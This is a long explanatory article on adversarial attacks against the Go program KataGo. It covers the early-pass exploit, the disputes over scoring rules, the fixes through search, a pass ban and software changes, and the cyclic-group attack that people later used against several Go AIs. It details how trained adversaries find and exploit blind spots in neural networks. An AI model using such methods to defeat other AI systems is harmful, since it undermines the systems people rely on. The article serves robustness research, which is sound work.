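All four scripts pass after KataGo passes if doing so wins the game. Otherwise they ignore the score, and none looks ahead. Edge did best against network 505 playing without search, winning 45% of its games as White. The scripts almost never won as Black, and their wins usually depended on komi.

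Komi alone could be enough for the script to win as White. Suppose White's stones lie along the edge, Black's are further in, and every empty region touches both colours. The empty points count for nobody, so each side scores only its stones. If neither side has captured anything, both have about the same number of stones, and White wins by roughly the komi of 6.5 points. If the script instead has the edge stones as Black, it loses by about the same amount. The trained adversary was far more effective, winning with either colour and often by more than 50 points.

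Network 127 did much worse against the scripts, losing every game to both Edge and Random when it played without search. Random moves were enough to expose its weakness, so the weakness doesn't depend on a carefully designed arrangement of stones. None of the scripts did well against either network once the network examined at least four positions before each move.

Network 505 was harder to beat, and a simple plan doesn't fully explain how the adversary beat it. Members of the team tried to copy the adversary's play by hand, but succeeded only after turning on an optional setting, off in all their experiments, that makes KataGo more willing to pass. They took this as a sign that the adversary might be doing something subtler than it appeared to.

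The adversary's poor results against number 127 support the same conclusion. By the end of its training, it was winning only about 22% of its games against this network, which lost every game to random moves. A general method for producing early passes should have done much better, so the adversary had probably learned details of when network 505 would pass, at the expense of tricks that worked on the older network. Another adversary, trained against number 127, did better against number 127 than against number 505.

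### A novice beats the adversary

The adversary beats KataGo without being good at Go. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a Go novice, easily beat it as both Black and White. FAR AI's *Human games* gives his margin as more than 250 points, so the adversary finished with fewer than 60 of the board's 361 points.

These games were not a perfect test, because the adversary's search still used KataGo's policy network to predict Wang's moves and so planned around passes that a human had no reason to make. The researchers doubt that a better model of Wang would have changed the result, since the adversary did not transfer well even from one KataGo network to another. A human player who captures the stray stones also leaves the adversary with little territory outside its corner.

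The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo without search, and KataGo without search would beat the novice. Wang and colleagues had wanted such a result because it distinguishes an attack on a particular weakness from a general improvement in play. If the adversary were stronger than KataGo overall, it should have beaten the novice too.

### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

A DeepMind team led by Finbarr Timbers had already used a similar method in 2020 to estimate how exploitable programs were in several two-player games, including Go. They trained an opponent to find the best response to each program. Like Wang's team, they adapted AlphaZero's training so that the search used the victim's own policy network. Wang's team added the series of older networks as victims and developed a more compute-intensive version of the search that also simulates the victim's search.

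The DeepMind team found a way to exploit a copy of AlphaZero that examined 800 positions before each move. They told Wang and colleagues that they had trained the copy with the original code for the full 800,000 steps and checked that it matched the original program. The copy was not public and had never played KataGo or a human, so Wang's team had to estimate its strength through chains of other programs.

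The estimates differ widely. On the scale where the best human had 3,845 points, a comparison through GNU Go, an older open-source program, put the copy at 3,174, around the level of the world's top 300 players. Two comparisons through Pachi, a stronger open-source program, gave 3,419 and 3,813. A fourth, through earlier versions of AlphaGo, put the copy slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat in 2016. Each comparison assumes that strength is transitive, and some span gaps of around 2,000 points, so even small errors in the method could matter. The copy was at least a very strong player and may have been superhuman.

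It is less clear how the DeepMind adversary won. The 2022 version of the team's paper contains very little about the adversary's play in Go. The 2020 version included a picture of a final board, and a participant in an online discussion of Wang's study recalled that the team had attributed the exploit there to a strange error in AlphaZero's evaluation of passes at the end of the game. Gleave compared the picture with his own team's games and thought it did not look like the other weakness they had found in KataGo, which allows an adversary to capture a large ring-shaped group.

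The 2020 experiments probably used a different copy of AlphaZero from the one in the strength estimates. The DeepMind team reported that the earlier copy won all its games against Pachi, which implies it played at least as well as a strong amateur.

If the description of the 2020 version is right, programs from two separate projects had trouble with passing, which makes a cause peculiar to KataGo, such as its Go-specific inputs or relaxed scoring rule, less likely. AlphaZero may have had less practice with final counts than KataGo, because it could resign losing games during self-play. But a picture of a final board does not show the moves that led to it, so it cannot establish whether AlphaZero passed while stray stones were still reducing its territory, as KataGo did, or misjudged the end of the game in some other way.

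## Whether the early pass was a mistake

Many Go players who looked at these games in 2022 thought KataGo had won them. In the Reddit thread that xutw21 started, one participant wrote that KataGo had passed correctly and that the only defect was in the counting. A self-described 6-dan player called the study worthless and an insult to the Go community. Wang and his co-authors replied that KataGo had lost under rules it had trained on. Both sides agreed about the board position, so the dispute is about which rules KataGo was playing under and whether its network had learned what they imply.

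### The case that KataGo had won

The critics read the boards correctly by the usual standards of Go. The adversary's scattered stones had no eyes and were unlikely to make any. In a game between people, a player in KataGo's position would have gained nothing by capturing them, and could have lost points under Japanese rules. FAR AI concedes that KataGo's confidence was "in a way" right, because it could easily have captured most of the stones.

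The rules that people use would also have given KataGo the win. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server (OGS) forum, a user notes that every rule set on that server includes a phase for removing dead stones. On KGS, players who disagree about dead stones after a game under Chinese rules resume play, which would have let KataGo capture the dead stones. One OGS forum user concluded that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset". The British Go Association describes the Tromp-Taylor rules as very similar to the New Zealand rules but not widely used.

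Gleave answered that Tromp-Taylor scoring is standard for evaluating Go programs and that Wu had used it to test KataGo against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Another participant in the Reddit thread objected that programmers use it only occasionally, as a convenience. How widely the rule is used doesn't determine whether the early pass was a mistake, since a player can make a mistake under an unusual rule too.

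Human customs differ from the researchers' setup in what a pass commits a player to, as well as in which stones count. Between people, a player who passes is proposing to stop, and can still go back and capture a dead group if the opponent disputes it. Even Tromp and Taylor allow for such an agreement in the comment on their rules. In the researchers' games, the second pass was final. With another turn, KataGo could have started capturing and would very probably have won, as it did in every test game where the researchers banned early passes.

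The boards were also less settled than some critics suggested. Pelrine noticed games in which the adversary could have captured stones and changed a group's status by playing twice in a row. KataGo could have answered the first move, so passing was not necessarily wrong even there, but a careful human player would have checked those places before passing.

### Which rules KataGo was playing under

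Some critics made a more serious charge, that KataGo had trained under one set of rules and lost under another. Its self-play rules did not require a player to capture enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. If KataGo's area had been pass-alive, the program would have been right to leave the stones there, and a count that ignored this rule would have turned a legitimate win into a loss.

Pelrine at first believed that this was the whole exploit. Gleave replied that KataGo's own code had scored the games, with the relaxation in force, and that the area was not pass-alive. (The only exceptions were the games against simple scripts, which did their own scoring, and the team checked that it agreed with KataGo's.) The area was not pass-alive because Black could have surrounded and captured its walls if KataGo had passed on every turn. The games ended before KataGo had divided the huge area it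 had outlined into the small, enclosed eyes that Benson's method looks for.

Pelrine then asked why the adversary's corner counted, since White could capture that too with unlimited free moves. If neither side had secure territory, White should have won by komi. Gleave explained that pass-alive status matters only for removing enemy stones before the count, and the corner contained none. Pelrine changed his mind and now saw "a lot of evidence" that the result involved more than an exploit of the rules. He later joined the team.

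According to a member of Wang's team, no area-scoring rule that KataGo has ever supported would have scored the team's sample games as wins for KataGo. This is because none of the options in *gtp_example.cfg*, KataGo's example settings file, removes stray stones from an area that isn't pass-alive. The options change the ban on repetition, the legality of suicide, and whether players give up a few points for eyes.

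The "button Go" option would have helped KataGo in a different way. Under this option, the first pass of the game earns half a point and doesn't count towards ending it. If KataGo had passed first and the adversary had passed in reply, KataGo would have had another turn, in which it could have begun capturing the stones. If KataGo had passed again, the count would still have favoured the adversary.

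Territory scoring would also have given KataGo a second chance. According to KataGo's rules page, two passes under territory scoring lead to two cleanup phases instead of a final count. In the second phase, players receive a point for each move, so they don't lose points when they fill in their own territory to capture dead stones. The pass that lost these games is therefore reasonable under another setting that the same network trained on.

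The researchers had set the rules to area scoring, and the network received that setting as part of its input. They had also run KataGo without its optional features for playing against people, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems nearly over. Most of their test games used a command for matches between copies of KataGo, which does not support these features. They turned the features off by hand for the other games, such as those against humans and other programs.

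Wang and colleagues use this to reject the idea that KataGo passed because it had "learned or is configured" to play like a person. Their argument addresses the configuration but not the learning. The network had trained on games in which it was right to pass with dead stones on the board, which is true of any pass under territory scoring and of the first pass in games with the button. Even with no human-friendly option on, it could have carried that habit over to area games without the button, where it loses the game.

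### How much of the training used these rules

Wang and colleagues write that games under KataGo's relaxed version of the Tromp-Taylor rules made up "a plurality" of the training data. They mean that no other combination of settings was more common and that some were rarer. In a footnote, they quote Wu's estimate that games under these exact rules made up "a few %" of the data. He estimates 10% or even 20% if the count includes games whose rules differ only in details that should not matter here, such as suicide and repetition.

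A few percent can be the largest share because KataGo has so many rule combinations. The settings file lists three rules on repetition, two on suicide and three on taxing eyes. Scoring can be by area, by area with the button, or by territory. This makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. If training had used them equally, each would have made up just under 2% of the games, or 11% if combinations that differ only in repetition and suicide rules were counted together. The actual mix was not equal, but these rough figures are close to both of Wu's.

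These rules made up a "plurality" of KataGo's training games, which was a small share but still a large number. If the exact rules accounted for 3% of its 56.6 million games, that would be about 1.7 million, or 18 times as many as the adversary played in its whole training, and the adversary's network still learned to predict the results of early passes. KataGo's network also trained on other area-scoring games without the button, in which the same pass would have been just as damaging, whatever the rule on taxing eyes.

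A shortage of relevant positions is therefore a more plausible explanation than a shortage of games under the right rules. One participant in the Reddit thread suggested that the losing side in self-play continues until it has nowhere left to play, by which time the winner has captured most of the dead stones. If so, a pass with many stray stones on the board would have decided few of the network's millions of games under the right rules.

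### First impressions and search

The LessWrong commenter who distinguished what KataGo was "programmed to be aware of" from what its network had learned took a middle position. In this view, the code and a little search handle uncaptured stones correctly, and only the network's immediate judgement misses the danger.

The commenter compared KataGo to a driver on a road strewn with realistic models of children, a few of which are real children. An alert driver would notice signs of life and slow down, but a tired one, driving by reflex, would eventually hit a child. The commenter didn't think driving lessons should change as a result. Training KataGo for such positions might take up some of its network's capacity or make it too reluctant to pass, with no benefit in normal games.

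Wu made a similar point in the Reddit thread, though he called the study good and interesting research overall. He noted that people misread optical illusions at first glance and correct themselves after a second or two of thought. He thought it unreasonable to expect a system to do well in unfamiliar situations without some form of search, by which he meant any extra computation used to re-examine a first instinct.

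KataGo's behaviour largely supports this account. With the rules unchanged, a modest search stops it from passing early in these positions, although eight visits a move are not enough against an adversary that simulates the search exactly. The mistake is unusually easy for a search to find, because the end of the game is only two passes away and the code can return the actual result. As Gleave pointed out, a search usually can't reach the end of the game and has to rely on the value estimate. If that estimate is wrong, even a lot of search may not correct it.

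Gleave also gave reasons to care about how the network plays without search. Some bots on KGS play this way and regularly beat strong players. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which reached a very high level in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, rely on their networks alone. He argued that training copies the results of search into the network, so a network without search should play about as well as an earlier version with it. Another participant replied that the network gets no practice against a trick that search always avoids in time.

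The commenter is right that the error was in the network, but the account doesn't explain what the network had learned. It may have learned nothing about how uncaptured stones count, or learned the rule well enough for ordinary endings but failed to apply it to the adversary's strange boards.

### Whether the pass served human users

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion defended the pass as good behaviour. The participant argued that people use KataGo to play and study Go, and would be annoyed if it kept playing to capture stones that both sides knew were dead. By this argument, KataGo's pass fitted what its users care about instead of a scoring rule that exists for the convenience of computers. An OGS forum user likewise thought that a version of KataGo that captured every dead stone would be less fun to play against.

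The pass would have suited a person playing under ordinary rules, but it is much harder to argue that KataGo passed for that reason. Its self-play training rewarded it for results as scored by the code, not for pleasing a human opponent. More search makes a program better at reaching the result it is aiming for, so a program aiming to win by human rules would still pass after looking further ahead. KataGo stops passing once its search finds the loss. The researchers had also switched off `friendlyPassOk`, a setting for human rule sets in which a player can safely pass before capturing all the dead stones.

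Even on a server with human rules, a bot's early pass can cause trouble, and people don't always treat it as a courtesy. In the OGS discussion, a former moderator recalls a player who found a way to make a bot pass too early and exploited it from several accounts. A second person then began using the same trick, and the moderator shut down the related bots until their owner fixed the fault a few days later. The moderator gives no technical details, so it isn't clear whether stray stones were involved.

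### Changing only the rules

Anyone with a copy of KataGo could test how well its network had learned the difference between area and territory scoring. They would take a position from one of the lost games, just before KataGo passed, and record the probability that the policy network gives to a pass, first with the scoring rule in its input set to area and then with it set to territory. The stones, earlier moves and komi would stay the same. The pass loses the game under area scoring and is harmless under territory scoring, so a network that had fully learned the difference would give it a much lower probability under area scoring.

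The button allows the same comparison if nobody has passed earlier in the game. This version is cleaner in one respect, because both settings use area scoring. The button adds half a point, which is negligible in these games, and stops the first pass from counting towards the end of the game.

The tester would also need ordinary endings in which one uncaptured stone decides the result. Without them, a network that had never learned the rule would look the same as one that had learned it only for familiar positions. The main possibilities lead to different predictions:

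| What the network learned | Pass probability in ordinary endings | Pass probability in the adversary's positions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the rules differ here | Similar under both rules | High under both rules |
| The difference, but only in familiar positions | Much lower when the pass loses | High under both rules |
| The difference, but too weakly on strange boards | Much lower when the pass loses | Somewhat lower when the pass loses, but still high |

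According to the release notes for KataGo 1.8.1, choosing a named rule set other than Tromp-Taylor also makes the program more willing to pass after its opponent has passed. Entering "japanese" would therefore change the program's passing behaviour as well as the network's input. To avoid this, the tester could set each rule separately in the settings file, changing only the scoring rule and keeping `friendlyPassOk` off. Reading the policy network's output directly, without search, would avoid most of the remaining complications.

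Nobody appears to have published this measurement. Wu examined the policy network in the team's published games and found that the adversary's positions tend to raise the probability of a pass. But this comparison between positions doesn't show what happens when the rules change and the position stays the same.

Without search, network 127 lost every game to a simple script that played random moves, while the later network 505 was harder to beat. The training between the two evidently taught the network something about when not to pass. It may have learned that stray stones are dangerous under area scoring, or it may just have become slower to pass under every rule.

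## What search, a ban on passing and later software changes repaired

There are three ways to stop KataGo's network 505 from passing too early: having the program look ahead before it moves, adding code to overrule the pass, or training the network further. Wang and colleagues tested the first two. David Wu also changed how KataGo handles passes, both before and after the attack.

### How a search finds the loss

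At each step of a walk through the tree, KataGo's search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + *α* × *p*(*c*) × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*)).

This is the adversary's formula, except that KataGo's search counts every position. *V*(*c*) is the average result after the move, here on a scale from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The second term is an exploration bonus. It favours moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search returns to the same move.

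Wang and colleagues describe two details of the search that matter for passes. The search can enter a finished position repeatedly, and each time it adds the scoring code's result to the average. The search values an untried move at the average of the position it is played from, minus a deduction.

Suppose KataGo is White on the illustrative board, where it loses by 43.5 points if both sides pass. Its policy network gives the pass a probability of 90% and gives 10% to a move that starts capturing the stray stones. The network estimates a 99% chance of winning in every unfinished position. It also expects the adversary to answer a pass with a pass. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *α* be 1 and ignore the deduction for untried moves. The first seven walks then go as follows:

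| Walk | Value of the formula for the pass | Value of the formula for the capture | Move followed | Result added | Average for the pass afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | equal | pass, as the more probable move | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.09 | pass, then a pass in reply | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | pass, then a pass in reply | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | pass, then a pass in reply | 0 | 0.25 |
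| 5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | pass, then a pass in reply | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.55 | capture | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 1.11 | capture | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The search reaches the end of the game on its second walk, and the code returns a loss. The search still follows the pass three more times, partly because the pass has a large bonus and partly because the untried capture is scored using an average that the losses have lowered. Once the search tries the capture, it keeps returning to it.

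A search of eight visits, counting the starting position as the first, would stop here with five visits to the pass and two to the capture. KataGo generally plays the most visited move, so it would pass even though its search had reached the loss four times. The next four walks all go to the capture, which overtakes the pass on the eleventh walk, so twelve visits are enough for KataGo to choose the capture.

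A participant in xutw21's Reddit thread had criticised the study on these grounds, writing that with very few visits, this kind of search is known to spend too long on a move that keeps returning the worst possible result. The participant believed that the move-selection method in a later version of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, would fix the problem. Gleave replied that the team would look into testing such methods.

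The search takes much longer to find the loss if the network assigns a low probability to the adversary's pass. Suppose it assigns 2% to the pass and 98% to an ordinary move. Both moves start with the same estimated value, so the exploration bonus decides which one the search tries. The bonus is proportional to 0.98/(1 + *n*) for the ordinary move, where *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and to 0.02 for the untried pass. The search therefore tries the ordinary move about 48 times before it first tries the pass.

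With the same 90% and 10% for KataGo's own moves, the first loss appears at about the 55th walk, and the capture overtakes the pass only at about the 120th. The deduction for untried moves would add to the delay.

KataGo plausibly assigns a low probability to the adversary's pass, because self-play probably contains few games in which an opponent wins by passing in reply. In the LessWrong discussion, Tony Wang wrote that KataGo can detect that its pass gives the adversary a forced win, but does not look far enough ahead to avoid passing when it searches very little.

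### How much search was enough

The adversary, using 200 visits a move, won all 160 test games against KataGo's network 505 playing without search. When KataGo used eight visits a move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15.3%, and giving the adversary more visits did not raise it.

One reason for the drop is that the adversary's model of KataGo left out the search, so the adversary planned around passes that the search would often reject. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version that ran a copy of KataGo's search at every position in its own tree where KataGo was to move. This multiplied the adversary's computation by roughly the number of visits KataGo used, but it raised the win rate to 87.8% against KataGo with eight visits. At 16 visits, this version won only 8% of its games, and at 32 or more the adversary could not win.

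The 87.8% shows that an eight-visit search still passes on many boards, and that an adversary able to predict the search can find them. FAR AI describes eight visits as about the limit of what the attack can exploit. When KataGo doesn't pass, it plays on until the board is very full, and the adversary loses. The sharp fall between 8 and 32 visits suggests that KataGo's network often gave the adversary's pass much more than the 2% in the second example.

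These results come from an adversary that trained only against opponents without search. An adversary trained to set up early passes against a searching KataGo might have done better. Gleave wrote in the Reddit thread that the team didn't know whether search made KataGo truly robust or only harder to exploit. Search probably does make it robust to this particular mistake, because the loss is only two passes away. Search protects much less against the cyclic-group attack.

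The necessary search also takes little computing time. One participant in the thread reported 200 visits a second on a GTX 1650, an inexpensive graphics card, so 32 visits would take about a sixth of a second. Wu wrote that KataGo typically uses millions or tens of millions of visits a move in competitions.

The first version of the study reported much more success against search than the final version. Its abstract gave a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman", which meant 64 visits. Gleave added in the thread that the rate dropped to 10% beyond 100 visits. In the final version, the adversary trained to exploit early passes wins no games at either setting.

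A software fault is the likeliest reason for the difference. According to a participant in the LessWrong discussion, Wu took positions from the published games in which KataGo had passed, and tried to reproduce the passes. The network alone was vulnerable, but with even a tiny amount of search KataGo no longer passed. The participant listed three possible explanations:

- KataGo's behaviour had changed since the older version that the team used.
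- The team's modifications to the program had broken something.
- The code that KataGo uses for matches against itself, which ran most of the test games, had a bug.

The participant thought Wu found the last of these explanations quite plausible. KataGo's release notes titled *New Neural Net Architecture!*, which also cover several earlier versions, list a fix for a bug in deciding when to suppress a pass. That bug would fit the first explanation, but the notes don't link it to these games, and the discussion did not settle which explanation is correct.

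The final figures are much closer to Wu's result than the first ones were, but the adversary still wins some games at eight visits. The remaining difference may be because Wu tested single positions, while an adversary has many chances during a game to reach a board where a short search fails.

Wu also objected to calling 64 visits near-superhuman. He wrote that KataGo needs about that much search to be superhuman in familiar positions, so one should expect it to need more in positions this far from its training.

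### Forbidding the pass

Wang and colleagues also stopped the attack by restricting when KataGo can pass. After the search finishes, their code sets the probability of a pass to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves, or its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory, where nothing the opponent does can capture its groups.

The code also prevents KataGo from playing inside that territory. Otherwise, a program that could no longer pass might fill its own liberties until it lost groups that had been safe.

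On the illustrative board, White has no pass-alive groups, so KataGo would have to keep playing and would normally capture the stray stones along the way. Under this ban, the adversary lost all 1,600 of its test games. The simple scripts failed too, apart from a few wins for Mirror, which copies KataGo's moves across a diagonal. Even network 127 now lost only to Mirror.

Wang and colleagues describe KataGo with the ban as roughly as strong as KataGo without it. In direct matches, the version with the ban won 456 of 1,000 games when neither side used search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. Both scores are about four percentage points below an even result. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so the ban probably does weaken KataGo, by about 30 Elo points.

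The ban on passing has a clear drawback in seki, where two groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. Wang and colleagues give an example in which Black is to move at the end of a game. Black's large group along the top is safe, as are White's two large groups, and there is a seki in the bottom left corner with two shared empty points. Unmodified KataGo, playing Black with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the ban and the same number of visits, it plays on one of the two shared points. White then plays on the other, captures the black stones and takes the whole corner. White wins by 25.5 points, so the move makes the result 34 points worse for Black.

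This happens because pass-alive status is too strict a test for deciding when a game is over. If the owner of a group in seki always passed, the opponent could eventually capture it, so Benson's method does not count the group as pass-alive. The shared points are therefore outside Black's pass-alive territory, and the code treats them as places where Black still has to play. More search wouldn't help, because the code removes the pass after the search is finished.

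The researchers found this problem when they trained another adversary against KataGo with the ban, starting from an early KataGo network called network 63. The adversary learned to set up seki positions of this kind consistently, but it lost to KataGo without the ban, so the repair had given KataGo a new weakness. Another adversary, trained from random weights, beat KataGo with the ban by capturing ring-shaped groups instead.

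Adding an exception for seki would require code that can recognise it, which Benson's method does not do. The ban already depends on knowledge specific to Go. The ban also makes KataGo keep playing games that are clearly won or lost, which Wang and colleagues say frustrates human opponents.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested changing the rules instead, by adding a cleanup phase to area scoring, like those KataGo has under territory scoring. KataGo could then pass early and still capture the stray stones before the final count. This would make the pass harmless without requiring the network to predict its consequences any better, but KataGo would still have the weakness under ordinary Tromp-Taylor rules.

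FAR AI contrasts the pass attack, which the team could patch by hand, with the cyclic-group attack, which kept working after further training. A ban can work against early passes because the dangerous move is always the same, but there is no single move to forbid when a program misjudges a large group.

### Changes to KataGo itself

KataGo has to suit human players as well as programs, and human players often want it to pass sooner. Version 1.8.1 introduced friendly passing for this purpose, according to its release notes, *Distributed Client Bugfixes, Friendly Passing, Engine Bugfixes*. If the opponent has just passed and no move would gain anything, KataGo more often passes in reply without first capturing dead stones. Friendly passing is off by default if the user sets the rules one by one.

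By this description, the feature acts only after an opponent passes, and in the attack KataGo passed first. But if friendly passing were on under a strict count, an adversary could pass as soon as it was ahead on the official score and wait for KataGo to end the game. Gleave said in the Reddit thread that switching off this and similar features made KataGo harder to exploit.

Version 1.8.1 also changed the score that KataGo reports after two passes to match its style of passing. Under Tromp-Taylor rules it reports the exact count, and under other rules it first removes the stones it estimates to be dead. KataGo's saved game records later switched to a similar estimate, replacing what the release notes call a "naive all-stones-are-alive score".

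After the attack became public, Wu made two further changes, which are described in *Various bugfixes for search and training*, the notes for KataGo version 1.12.4. One addressed positions where the network's first estimate is badly wrong but a search would normally correct it. If the search tried a pass, a pass in reply could greatly delay or even prevent the correction. Wu added what the notes call "a crude hack" to reduce the problem, under a setting named `enablePassingHacks`.

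In the pass attack, a search corrects the network's mistake by trying the opponent's pass, but trying that pass can also hide a mistake. Suppose KataGo's network rates a large group as safe when the opponent could capture it in a few moves. If the search tries passes by both sides, the game ends in that line with the group still on the board. The code counts the group as alive and KataGo appears to win, although a good opponent would capture the group instead of passing. A finished game has no further moves to examine, so extra visits there add more wins to the average without bringing the search any closer to the capture.

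The other change concerned how the search treats game endings under different rules. If the search counted every stone as alive under rules that let players remove dead stones by agreement, it could evaluate a harmless pass as a losing one. The new version accounts for this difference between rules when both sides pass within a line the search is examining. Wu intended the two changes to fix a rare oddity in recent versions of KataGo, discovered only a week or two before the release. The pass attack doesn't appear in the notes.

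Another KataGo setting, `conservativePass`, is a precaution about passing that can also lose games. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* describes an adversary that passes on its first few moves. When KataGo is White, it could reply with a pass, end the game at once and win by komi. The setting, which is on by default, prevents this, so the game continues and the adversary goes on to attack a large group. The adversary won 91.5% of its games against a KataGo network with 512 visits and 5% against the same network with 4,096. Turning `conservativePass` off defeats the adversary.

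All of these repairs put knowledge into code, and none directly changes the network's own estimates. Search lets KataGo consult the scoring rules before it passes, the researchers' ban uses Benson's method, and the release notes describe changes to settings and to the search. The network could still learn from the new treatment of game endings if that treatment affects self-play, because it is trained to copy the search's choices. But `enablePassingHacks` should have no effect on self-play, because it is off by default except when people play against KataGo or use it for analysis.

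In the Reddit thread, Wu proposed an experiment to teach the network the missing knowledge. KataGo would train on more positions like the adversary's, learning both to avoid the pass and to expect the opponent to pass in reply. Researchers would then freeze the network and train a new adversary against it. If a slightly different adversary succeeded, the network would have learned only a narrow defence. If every new adversary failed, the original weakness would look more like a simple lack of practice.

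Wu's proposal would teach KataGo's network to give its own pass a lower probability, which would protect it when it plays without search. The network would also learn to expect the opponent's pass, and this would help when KataGo searches. In the example, raising the probability of the opponent's pass from 2% to near certainty cuts the number of walks KataGo needs to reject its own pass from about 120 to 11.

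## Misjudging whether a ring-shaped group can be captured

KataGo's other serious weakness is that it lets its opponent surround and capture a large group that even a beginner might have saved. The capture happens during play, long before scoring, under a rule common to every version of Go, so the objections to the early-pass games don't apply. Players using either Japanese or Chinese rules would agree that KataGo had lost.

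In most of these games, the captured stones form a closed ring around a smaller enemy group. Unlike a ring around empty points, which has at least one eye, a ring around enemy stones may have none, and it shares its inner liberties with the group it encloses. If the opponent also closes off the outside, the two sides are in a race, and the group that runs out of liberties first is lost. KataGo could usually win the race easily. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that the enclosed group has few liberties and cannot defend itself, so KataGo only has to capture it in time.

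### How the adversary found the weakness

Wang and colleagues found this weakness, without knowing about it beforehand, by training a new adversary against KataGo with the ban on passing. The adversary first played against network 39, a small network from early in KataGo's training, and progressed to network 505 without search. The researchers then raised KataGo's visits per move in steps, mostly by doubling, to 131,072.

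Before the adversary began using the ring, it had another method. About 40% of the way through its training, it was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties, surrounded by kos and by loose stones that KataGo could have captured at once. KataGo often lost such a group by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep its stones connected. This method worked against network 505 without search but almost never when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Network 39 became harder to beat at this stage. It seems to have captured loose stones whether or not it needed to, as human beginners do, which often happened to save its large group.

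The adversary switched mainly to rings about halfway through its training. It began to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits only near the end, by building traps that closed further in advance. Training took 2,223 days of V100 time, equivalent to 14% of the computation used to train network 505, while the early-pass adversary had needed 0.13%. Most of the computation went into KataGo's long searches, since the adversary played only about a million games.

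The finished adversary won all 1,048 of its test games against network 505 without search, but it is still a poor Go player. On KGS it played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Tony Wang beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

### One game from bait to capture

Kellin Pelrine analysed a typical game for FAR AI. An earlier version of the adversary played White, and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and the ban on passing. White opened so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% by move 9. Pelrine agreed that Black had a large advantage.

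At move 20, White began building the bait, a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. White played most of its other stones near the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helped later, because a program that is strong in an area can safely ignore a few enemy moves there.

White started using the "dead" stones at move 74. Over the next hundred or so moves, Black's stones in the top left formed a loop around the bait, while White gradually closed in from outside. Until White's move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. KataGo didn't, and after move 189 the ring could not escape. White won by 83.5 points.

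KataGo's estimate in these games usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, but sometimes it swings back and forth. In another game, in which KataGo used 4,096 visits, its estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It fell and recovered once more before the adversary, playing Black, captured the ring at move 273. A ko fight was under way, which can change who is winning, but the adversary's own estimate moved much more slowly. So KataGo's search probably found the danger on some turns and missed it on others.

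### Why more search helps so little

A search of 32 visits stops the early pass, but the ring attack still beats KataGo in most games at much larger searches. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 95.7% of 1,052 games with the ban on passing and 97.3% of 1,000 games without it. It lost 82% of 50 games with one million visits and 72% of 50 with ten million. The adversary used only 600 visits throughout.

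The difference is how soon the search can detect the network's error. It detects a mistaken early pass as soon as it tries a pass in reply, because that ends the game. With a ring, the network doesn't rate the position as bad until the ring has been captured. In 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to save the ring came on average 8.4 moves before the capture. The search has to follow the right sequence for that long, while the network estimates a nearly certain win at almost every position along the way. Most of the visits go to other moves, which the network rates just as highly.

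More search still improves KataGo's judgement. Pelrine picked ten positions from games against the earlier adversary, each from the last point at which KataGo could still win. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

The final adversary set deeper traps. The researchers took five positions from games it had won against KataGo at a million visits, then gave KataGo a billion visits to find the saving move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions came from games KataGo had lost, they don't give a failure rate for a billion visits. But the result makes it unlikely that faster hardware alone will solve the problem, because a billion visits is already about a hundred times what programs use in tournaments against each other.

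### How people use the attack

Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's games and could play it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 even games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and also beat it after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

His win against KataGo followed the same course as the adversary's. He had placed the bait by move 36, and by move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Meanwhile, a human player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

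Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only on KataGo and its search still predicted KataGo's moves. These win rates are low, but a novice-level player should win none of those games. The human wins also make it very unlikely that the attack depends on a finely tuned pattern of stones that causes errors in only one network.

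### A count that may go round the ring

David Wu thinks that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once, as he explained in 2023 in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between immediate neighbours, so the network must count a long group's liberties step by step along the group. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. For example, a count of three liberties might reach a stone from the east, increase to four with the stone's own liberty, and continue west.

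Passing a running total of liberties from stone to stone works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, because every message eventually reaches an end. In a ring, a message can keep circulating. Suppose a black ring of 20 stones surrounds a four-by-four area and has five liberties, each touching a single stone. If the total moves one stone clockwise in each layer, it returns to its starting point after 20 layers with the correct count of five. The message doesn't record where it began, so it continues, and the total reaches ten after 40 layers. If the White group in the race has seven liberties, Black is two behind but seems to be three ahead, so there seems to be no need to hurry.

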